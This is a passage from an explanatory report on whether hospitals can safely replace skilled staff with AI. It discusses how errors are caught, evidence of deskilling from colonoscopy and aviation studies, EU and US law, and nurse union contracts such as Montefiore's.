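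Finally, a skilled person backed up the AI and its user. A radiologist read every mammogram, cardiologists reviewed the ultrasound pictures, and Njeri could send the infant to a specialist. Penda fits this least well, because its officers deal with almost any illness and decide most cases alone. Researchers there also found clear improvements in the records but no clear improvement in patients' recovery.

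A proposal to replace staff is more convincing if it meets all these conditions. A tool that checks heart tracings for one dangerous rhythm, with a nurse free to go to the patient, comes fairly close. Proposals fall further short if the tool must monitor a ward for anything that might go wrong, or if they remove the specialist whom less-trained staff would consult when in doubt.

### How a good average hides missed errors

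As an AI improves, its errors become rarer and affect its users' average score less. The table below applies the mammogram readers' results to AIs that are wrong less often than the one in the experiment. The readers' overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy when the AI is right and their accuracy when it is wrong, weighted by the share of cases of each kind.

| Reader's experience | Overall accuracy, AI wrong in 30% of cases | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 1% |
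|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 62% | 77% | 79% |
| Moderate | 64% | 78% | 81% |
| Very experienced | 71% | 80% | 82% |

The gap between the least and most experienced readers shrinks from nearly ten percentage points to under three, although each group's catch rate is the same in every column. If inexperienced readers caught none of the errors made by an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, their overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points, so a board could not tell from this average whether anyone was checking.

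Over 10,000 mammograms, an AI with a 1% error rate makes 100 errors. The inexperienced readers would miss about 80 of them and the very experienced readers about 55. If some of those errors are overlooked cancers, the 25 extra misses may matter more to patients than a small change in the average.

The table probably overstates how well everyone catches errors, because it assumes that people catch the same share however rare errors become. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that this share will fall as errors become rarer. A reader who has seen 99 correct suggestions has less reason to examine the next one than a reader who has just seen three wrong ones.

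An AI can also repeat an error more widely than one person can. If a sepsis model underrates the risk in patients on a certain drug, it will do so on every ward that uses it, day and night. The model's average performance may still look good because few patients take the drug, but almost all of those who do will get a falsely reassuring result, and less-trained staff are unlikely to question it.

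An ordinary pilot will include too few AI errors to show how often staff catch them. If the AI is wrong in 1% of 500 cases, staff would see about five errors. If they caught four, the catch rate would be 80%, but the confidence interval would run from about 28% to 99%. To measure the catch rate properly, a hospital has to collect cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, or plant errors in simulated cases as the researchers did, and report the catch rate separately from the overall score.

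## Checking whether the remaining experts keep their skill

A hospital that cuts skilled posts relies more on the experts it keeps. They supervise the less-trained staff, answer their questions and take over when the AI fails. If working alongside AI makes these experts worse at noticing problems, the hospital will miss more errors than it would expect from the number of skilled staff who left.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a 2026 survey in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of doctors worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few researchers have measured such a loss, and most of the medical evidence comes from studies of doctors looking for growths in the bowel.

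### Practice, attention and learning

Suppose a ward's warning system fails one night, two years after the hospital installed it, and a nurse overlooks a patient who is getting worse. She may have lost some of her skill because she has had little practice at judging such patients unaided since the system arrived. This loss builds up slowly and lasts until she practises again. Or she may still have the skill but now only glance at patients, because an alert usually comes first. Attention can slip within weeks and may recover as quickly. If she qualified after the system arrived, she may never have learned to recognise the signs.

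A hospital can detect skill lost through lack of practice by testing the same people before the AI arrives and again after a long period of use. It can detect a loss of attention only by testing them while they use the AI in their normal work. Neither test works for newcomers, who have no earlier score, so the hospital would have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

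During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. If the AI caused the fall, then after it arrived,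 doctors working without it missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one in 17 patients.

The confidence interval comes from the standard error of the difference between the two rates:

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) = 0.0229, or 2.29 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.5 points, so the 95% interval around the observed fall of 6.05 points runs from 1.6 to 10.5. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats every examination as independent, although the same 19 doctors did all of them. A model that allowed for differences between the doctors, and for patients' age and sex, gave an odds ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

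#### Changes in the patients

The later patients included more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate because men tend to have more adenomas. They were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had fallen by five percentage points, the detection rate would have dropped by only about one point, so age cannot explain much of the fall.

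The researchers could not adjust for a more worrying change. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from the waiting list. People who had been waiting may have had milder complaints and fewer adenomas. The detection rate fell in every category of reason for the examination, but the reason was unknown for 40% of the later patients.

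When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so with similar patients the doctors should have exceeded their old rate of 28.4%. Either their own searching had worsened too much for the AI to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If a change in patients lowered the expected rate by three points, to 25.4%, then the AI made no difference when it was on, and the doctors fell three points short of the expected rate when it was off, a gap that chance could explain.

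#### Workload and the three-month window

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also objected that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried, according to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. But some of the added colonoscopies replaced screening examinations, which the study did not count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

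Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. This is a good argument against blaming a lack of practice, especially since the doctors still did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, but a weaker one against the possibility that they had become less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

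The fall was also uneven. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change compatible with no real loss. Doctors who do unusually well for three months tend to return towards their usual level afterwards, with or without AI, and this could explain part of the women's steep drop.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this Polish study. The result justifies measuring unaided performance wherever a hospital introduces AI, but it is too uncertain for a board to treat the six-point drop as an estimate of what its own staff would lose.

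### Norway: testing after the AI is gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists over 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards.

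After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well without AI at the end as at the start. But they had gained well over a year's experience in between, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

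Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI, which would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of ability. This is only partly reassuring, because hospitals rarely withdraw a tool for months and are more likely to lose it for a night. The Polish conditions are closer to a short outage, in which staff who normally use the tool have to work without it.

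### Japan: three years of mixed use

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The doctors worked both with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection using a running total that rises or falls as a doctor does better or worse than expected.

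Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced continued to improve without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. Doctors selected for a high starting detection rate would usually have a slightly lower rate when measured again, so the stronger group probably improved more than the results show. The same effect should have raised the weaker group's rate, so the lack of significant change there could hide a small loss of skill.

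*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It noted that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI were among the researchers. The editorial wrongly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all the doctors in that study were highly experienced. The Japanese study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so nobody can tell how much its doctors would have improved without it. Three years of ordinary learning could have offset a loss of skill.

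#### The dispute over advanced growths

Henry and East challenged the reassuring interpretation in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They pointed out that doctors working without AI had detected more large adenomas, more high-grade ones (closer to becoming cancer), and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

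In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues reported 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They gave percentages of 4.6% and 3.0% for the high-grade adenomas. These appear to be shares of the growths found, not of the patients examined, because 79 is only 3.4% of 2,356 patients. If AI helps doctors find more small growths, the share of serious ones will fall even if the number of serious ones stays the same.

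The difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears when the comparison is made per patient. The difference in cancers remains, but it is less certain than the letter's P value of 0.001 suggests. If each of the 47 cancers had been equally likely to occur in either group, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur about 4% of the time.

The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and Okumura and colleagues argue that AI would make little difference to finding growths of that size. They think the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. That is plausible, but it weakens their main conclusion, because differences large enough to double the number of cancers could also hide a decline in the doctors' detection rate.

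### The Veterans Affairs study

The largest study of AI in colonoscopy, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), covered about 334,000 examinations in the US Veterans Health Administration. It compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

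When the same doctors work both with and without AI, a decline in their unaided work makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues identified this problem in earlier trials. The Veterans study avoids it because doctors at the comparison facilities did not have the devices. The gain from AI was still about five percentage points, which is good evidence for adding AI to a team of qualified endoscopists.

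The study did not measure how those endoscopists performed without AI after they got it. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the researchers had no record of which examinations used the devices. About three-quarters of the endoscopists who answered a survey said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, so the 54.9% figure includes examinations both with and without AI.

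Suppose doctors used the AI in 80% of examinations. An average detection rate of 54.9% could then result from finding adenomas in 56% of patients with the AI and 50.7% without it, in which case nobody would have lost any skill. The same average could also result from rates of 57% with the AI and 46.5% without it, in which case unaided detection would have dropped by more than four points. Dominitz and colleagues describe the effect on skill as undetermined.

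The table shows what each study measured. The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least five millimetres and the others are for adenomas, so rates can be compared only within a row.

| Study and doctors | Without AI, before | Without AI, later | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | Patients may have had fewer adenomas |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | Could have missed a fall of five points |
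| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | Ordinary learning could hide a loss |
| Okumura and colleagues, 53 of varied ability | At least 25% or below 25%, by group | No decline | No doctors who never used AI |
| Dominitz and colleagues, 269 with AI | 50.7% | Not measured | No record of when doctors used AI |

The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities. A future study there will have no AI-free comparison group unless the organisation keeps one. It could still start recording which examinations use the tool.

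### Experiments outside medicine

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from that of changes in patients or workload, though so far they have used simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Some participants could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

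| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no earlier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, repeat with a pretest | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the AI. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more people who were poor at fractions. In the repeat, everyone took a short test before they could use the AI. The two groups then had similar numbers of exclusions, and the effect shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

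Participants who had used AI also skipped more problems, and the difference was significant in two of the three experiments. This suggests that they were making less effort, as well as being out of practice. In the repeat experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of this difference may come from differences between the people who ask for answers and those who ask for hints.

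The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. The participants also faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A nurse with a sick patient has much stronger reasons to keep trying, but is also busier and more tired than someone at home with a fractions test.

A smaller trial bears more directly on catching errors. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then tested what they had learned. The engineers with the assistant produced working code but were poorly prepared to check it. According to Scientific American, they averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding faults in the code.

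Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When their firm took the software away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A study of three months, or even three years, could easily miss this slow loss of skill through lack of practice.

### What pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of experts supervising machines that do part of their old job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument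 had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that manual control can suffer too. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach without automation. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the results.

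If the pattern holds in hospitals, a nurse who has worked with automatic monitors for years could probably still take blood pressure by hand, but would find it harder to track how each patient was changing and to notice when a monitor was wrong. An annual check of practical techniques would not reveal a decline in these skills. Long service would not rule it out, since a nurse with 20 years' experience may have spent the last five mostly watching screens.

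### Trainees who learn alongside AI

Besides never-skilling, new staff risk learning the AI's mistakes as facts, which educators call mis-skilling. Nan Liu, a biomedical data scientist at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, and his colleagues describe how never-skilling might happen. Students may not develop their own reasoning because the AI supplies the answer, may not learn when to distrust it, and may lose the habit of asking how sure they are. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports this account, along with the view of Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati, that nobody has yet done the matched comparisons that would test it.

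Some trainees have done better after learning with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts during training to search more carefully.

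This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the comparison rests on six people who were not randomly assigned. Detection rates among trainees in an earlier study ranged from 14% to 36%, so one naturally gifted doctor in the AI group could have produced much of the gap. The 6,000 patients make the estimate for each doctor more precise, but three doctors are still too few to represent everyone who trains with AI.

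Randomised trials of AI in teaching have had mixed results:

- *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 trainee radiologists learning to read breast ultrasound. Those who learned with computer assistance scored 52, those whom an expert taught in person scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38.
- *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* randomised 45 first-year trainees. The most successful group used ChatGPT and spent an hour a week with a senior doctor who evaluated and corrected its answers. This hour replaced private study, so the group did not get extra time.
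- Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, gave 79 students an hour's training in finding tooth decay on X-rays, with or without AI. The next day, working without AI, the groups scored 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60.

The dental result is weak evidence that AI does no harm. Both groups scored slightly lower after their hour of training than before it, so neither kind of training taught them much. The trial therefore cannot show whether AI teaching works as well as ordinary teaching.

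The amount of practice and the difficulty of the task may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes one study in which AI training helped medical students spot hip fractures and another in which it made no significant difference to how well students read chest X-rays. Students in the first study practised on 100 cases and looked only for hip fractures. Those in the second had 15 cases, and the AI was less accurate because it had to identify many different problems. A nurse learning to recognise deterioration faces a task more like reading chest X-rays.

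AI therefore does not always stop people from learning, and learning with it can be better than studying alone. But the ultrasound trainees who did best had a senior doctor to correct the AI's answers. A hospital that replaces its experienced nurses loses such teachers, and its newcomers may get less practice if assistants take over observation rounds.

Educators disagree about when to introduce the tools. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. Liu's group would then have students find and correct the AI's errors before they learn to work with it routinely. Turner's college uses AI exercises from the first year. AI can hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it, according to an editorial on the Veterans study cited by Calafiore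 (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. An assessment that lets trainees use the AI would not reveal this lack of skill.

### The missing studies of nurses

No published study appears to have measured how well nurses catch errors before a hospital introduces AI and again after they have used it for months or years. The survey in which 70% of nurses feared losing skills did not measure whether they had lost any. Trials of AI in nurse education do not provide that before-and-after comparison either. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, includes nursing students, but the outcomes it gives as examples are procedure time, technical skill, history-taking and communication, not catching a colleague's or a machine's mistakes.

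Colonoscopy is easier to study than nursing because a laboratory can confirm the result of each examination, while what nurses catch often goes unrecorded. But the colonoscopy results may not carry over well to ward nurses, because an endoscopist searches a video for one kind of object, a job closer to a telemetry technician's. Nurses who stay at the bedside may also keep more of their skill than those who move to a video desk.

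The colonoscopy studies also left the teams in place, so none of them tested what happens when a hospital introduces AI, halves the number of experts and gives the rest more people to supervise. If a hospital makes all these changes in the same month without first measuring how many errors its nurses catch unaided, it will not be able to tell later whether the remaining nurses have lost skill or just have less time.

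## What law and labour contracts require before staff are replaced

Before replacing nurses, a hospital does not have to show that those who remain will keep their skills. European law regulates hospital AI and, to a lesser degree, the people who oversee it. A few American states regulate how many nurses a ward must have. Hardly any rule covers both AI and staffing levels, so anyone judging a proposal has to check whether each rule protects the number of staff, their qualifications, or only the presence of a human who could step in.

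| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Number of staff | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not protected | "Competence", but no particular licence |
| California nurse ratios | In force | Protected | At least half must be registered nurses |
| Oregon nurse ratios | In force | Protected | Registered nurses, with an exception for up to half |
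| US conditions for hospitals | In force | "Adequate", with no figure | A registered nurse supervises each patient's care |
| US device law | In force | Not protected | Not protected |
| State laws on the title "nurse" | In force | Not protected | Software may not pose as a nurse |
| Montefiore union contract | In force, but its meaning is disputed | A meeting if AI reduces staffing | AI may not override reasonable clinical decisions |

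### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which in hospitals include AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency and AI in medical devices that an outside body must certify. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay aware of automation bias.

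The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in the role. A nursing assistant with a short course and permission to override the system might meet this standard, while a registered nurse whose hospital does not let her change a risk score might not. The article also leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources and sets no limit on how many patients one overseer may cover, so a hospital could comply whether one competent person covers ten patients or two hundred.

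Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Before using it, they must inform the affected staff and their representatives, but Article 26 does not require them to negotiate. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a hospital that wants to study loss of skill by comparing its staff's performance over several years will need to keep them longer.

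Inspectors may struggle to enforce the oversight rule. Traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is "effective", partly because that depends on people's awareness of automation bias, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A training certificate is poor evidence of such awareness, since the doctors in Pakistan who followed planted chatbot errors had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

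#### Dates and exemptions

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used for emergency triage. They will apply to AI built into medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the high-risk rules will cover a model lawfully put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies of the same model, so a private hospital could buy a sepsis device in 2029 whose model first went on sale in 2027 and never have to follow Article 26 for it. Even older systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, so the rules should then cover many public hospitals. Any hospital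 can adopt the Article 26 standard voluntarily, and a safety board could make that a condition of approving a proposal.

The rules for medical devices may loosen further. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. It may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26. The European Commission (2025) separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where Article 26 does not apply directly, but the July 2026 amendments did not move them.

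Software that only drafts notes will probably fall outside the high-risk group, because the amendments exclude tools meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency from the definition of a safety function. A tool can still meet the definition if its failure would endanger health. A draft that left out a drug allergy could endanger a patient, so the classification of note-drafting software is open to argument.

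Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July 2026 the law has stated that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Nurse ratios in California and Oregon

California requires one licensed nurse for every five patients on medical and surgical wards, and one for every two in intensive care, at all times. Only licensed nurses who give direct care count, so a hospital cannot meet the ratio with software or nursing assistants. But up to half of them may be vocational nurses, the state's name for practical nurses. A hospital with 40 surgical patients needs eight licensed nurses. If all eight are RNs, it could replace four with vocational nurses and still meet the ratio, unless its system for rating patients' needs required more RNs. That would cut the share of RNs from 100% to 50%, a much larger drop than the ten points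 that Lasater and colleagues linked to higher mortality.

A separate California statute comes closer to protecting the catching of errors. It forbids hospitals from assigning unlicensed staff to nursing functions in place of a registered nurse. Even under a registered nurse's supervision, unlicensed staff may not assess a patient's condition. An assistant can therefore take a blood pressure reading, but a hospital cannot have the assistant decide whether an AI's low-risk score fits the patient.

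Oregon's ratio, now one nurse to four patients on adult medical and surgical wards, counts only RNs, but a hospital's nurse staffing committee can approve an "innovative care model" in which other clinical staff fill up to half of the RN places. Forty patients could then have as few as five RNs instead of ten. Managers and direct-care nurses have equal numbers on the committee, so managers cannot pass such a model alone. The committee must reapprove the model every two years, and could refuse unless the hospital produces figures on missed errors.

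Neither ratio expressly settles whether a licensed nurse on video counts toward it. Khairat and Clipper described the question as open across the United States. California's test requires direct care and responsibility for particular patients, which a video nurse who handles discharges for several hospitals would have trouble meeting. A video nurse who watched the same four patients all night would have a stronger case. A hospital that wants to count remote nurses should get the state regulator's answer in writing before it changes the roster.

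### Titles, clinical decisions and federal rules

Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using the title of nurse. A California law that took effect at the same time bars AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving advice when none is. These laws protect patients from being misled, but they don't stop a hospital from replacing a nurse with a product called a care assistant.

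Some states also regulate the use of AI in clinical decisions. California insurers may not let AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary; a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must decide. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. A hospital or insurer could comply with these laws while giving the reviewer too many cases to read properly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so a hospital relying on such a law should confirm that it is still in force.

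The main federal rules on hospital staffing apply to hospitals that take Medicare or Medicaid patients, which nearly all do. They require "adequate numbers" of nurses and other staff, and a registered nurse (RN) immediately available when a patient needs one. An RN must also supervise and evaluate each patient's care, and assign it to staff according to the patient's needs and the staff's competence. These requirements give a chief nurse reasonable grounds to refuse an unsafe assignment. But the rules set no specific staffing numbers, so inspectors usually have to judge adequacy after something has gone wrong.

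Federal device law regulates the manufacturer. Since 2016, software that advises health professionals has been exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice and does not have to rely mainly on that advice. Software that analyses scans or heart tracings does not qualify. The exemption depends on a user who can judge the software's reasoning, but the Food and Drug Administration does not control whom the hospital assigns to use it. If a hospital replaces that user with someone who cannot judge the reasoning, it removes the safeguard that justified leaving the software unregulated.

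### The Montefiore utilization review nurses

Union contracts can fill some of these gaps, and the dispute at Montefiore in the Bronx is an early test of such a contract. More than 15,000 nurses at three New York hospital systems returned to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike. AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026) lists enforceable nurse-to-patient staffing standards among their gains. Those standards do little for utilization review nurses, who deal with insurers and have no ward patients.

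The Montefiore contract also has two clauses on AI, quoted in Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026). If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to provide care, the hospital must meet the union to "avoid those impacts". The hospital must not require nurses to use AI that overrides their reasonable clinical decisions.

When Montefiore's twelve utilization review nurses returned from the strike, they had to use a Datavant tool that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. According to Truthdig, they thought it was meant to clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal. On 28 May the hospital sent them letters eliminating their positions in 45 days, on 12 July. One of the nurses, Marilyn Shuler, had worked there for 39 years.

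The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) filed a grievance, arguing that Montefiore had not held the required meeting. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Shuler asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support the nurses. The union later filed a second grievance because it suspected that managers were doing work Datavant was supposed to cover. If the union is right, the hospital may have removed the nurses before the new arrangement could cover all their work.

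Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson told the Bronx Times that the technology was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*). A nurse said management had told staff that Datavant was not AI. Jacobin, a left-wing magazine sympathetic to the union, reports that executives claim not to know exactly which technology Datavant uses, and that the AI clause may therefore not apply. Datavant describes itself on its website as an AI platform.

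Whatever its merits under the contract, this is a weak position for a hospital to take on safety, because a hospital that does not know how a contractor does the work cannot know what errors to expect. The clause is also too narrow, since it applies only if the technology is AI and causes the loss of staff. A clause covering any technology or outside contract that takes over nurses' work would have avoided the argument. Even then, the quoted wording would require the hospital to meet and try to avoid the impact, but would not ban layoffs.

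#### How far a paperwork role affects safety

Shuler said most of the cases were complex and did not fit a template. According to TechSpot, she told The Guardian that her work often involved discussing medication changes and discharge planning. NYSNA argues that if complicated cases are dropped, a diagnosis could be missed or an operation never approved.

The second risk is more convincing than the first. A reviewer does not diagnose patients, and a doctor is normally already treating a hospital patient while the insurer considers the claim. But a poorly argued case could delay a transfer to rehabilitation, push a patient to leave early or hold up planned surgery. A nurse who reads the whole chart may also notice a contradiction the ward has missed, and someone who only selects the documents an insurer wants has less reason to look for one. One nurse said management had described the new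 task as clicking on the needed items in the chart, without making clear whether a nurse or a machine would do it.

Federal rules offer these nurses little protection. They generally require a hospital's utilization review committee to include at least two doctors, who take part before the hospital declares an admission unnecessary, but they do not require nurses to prepare the cases. To find out whether patients have lost anything, Montefiore could compare insurers' refusals, successful appeals and delayed discharges before and after July, and have experienced nurses re-read a sample of the charts.

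The contract lets the twelve nurses use their seniority to move into other posts at the hospital, though some chose to retire. Redeployment protects a nurse's income, but the hospital keeps the error check only if someone still does the old job. The case would probably not appear in official layoff figures. Since 2025, New York has asked on its layoff notice form whether automation contributed, but it requires the form only when at least 25 people lose their jobs.

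### Allegheny General and Kaiser Permanente

On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that runs until October 2029. According to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026), the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is intended to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. The union, which represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there, says the contract also raises staffing levels across units.

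Linking AI to staffing ratios may be stronger than Montefiore's promise of a meeting, because a union can count the nurses on a shift without proving what the software did. Its strength depends on the agreement's wording, which Goldstein does not quote. The agreement would need to state whether video nurses count towards the ratio and whether it covers nurses who, like Montefiore's reviewers, have no patients of their own.

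Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, and an alliance of its unions reached an agreement on AI in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of AI. The negotiators had different understandings of "inception", the point at which workers' involvement should begin. Montefiore shows why the timing matters, because its nurses had been using Datavant for months before they learned that their jobs would be cut.

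Early involvement may also reveal cuts that do not eliminate posts. Peter Lazes and Paul Clark, who study labour relations in health care at Penn State, told Jacobin that some managers use AI scheduling to remove the overlap between shifts and transfer information electronically instead. The number of nurses stays the same, so a clause about reduced staffing might not apply. But the nurse going home can no longer tell the next one during that overlap that a patient seems unlike himself. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, 12% of respondents said their handovers included AI, and 48% of those said its assessments did not match their own. The union opposes AI without safeguards and surveyed its own members, so the figures may overstate the problem.

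### Who answers for an error

A nursing assistant on a night shift might see a green risk score, record that a patient with sepsis is "sleepy" and not call anyone. If the patient dies, the assistant, the RN in charge, the hospital and the software's maker could all bear some responsibility, and the law in most places has no special rule for dividing it among them.

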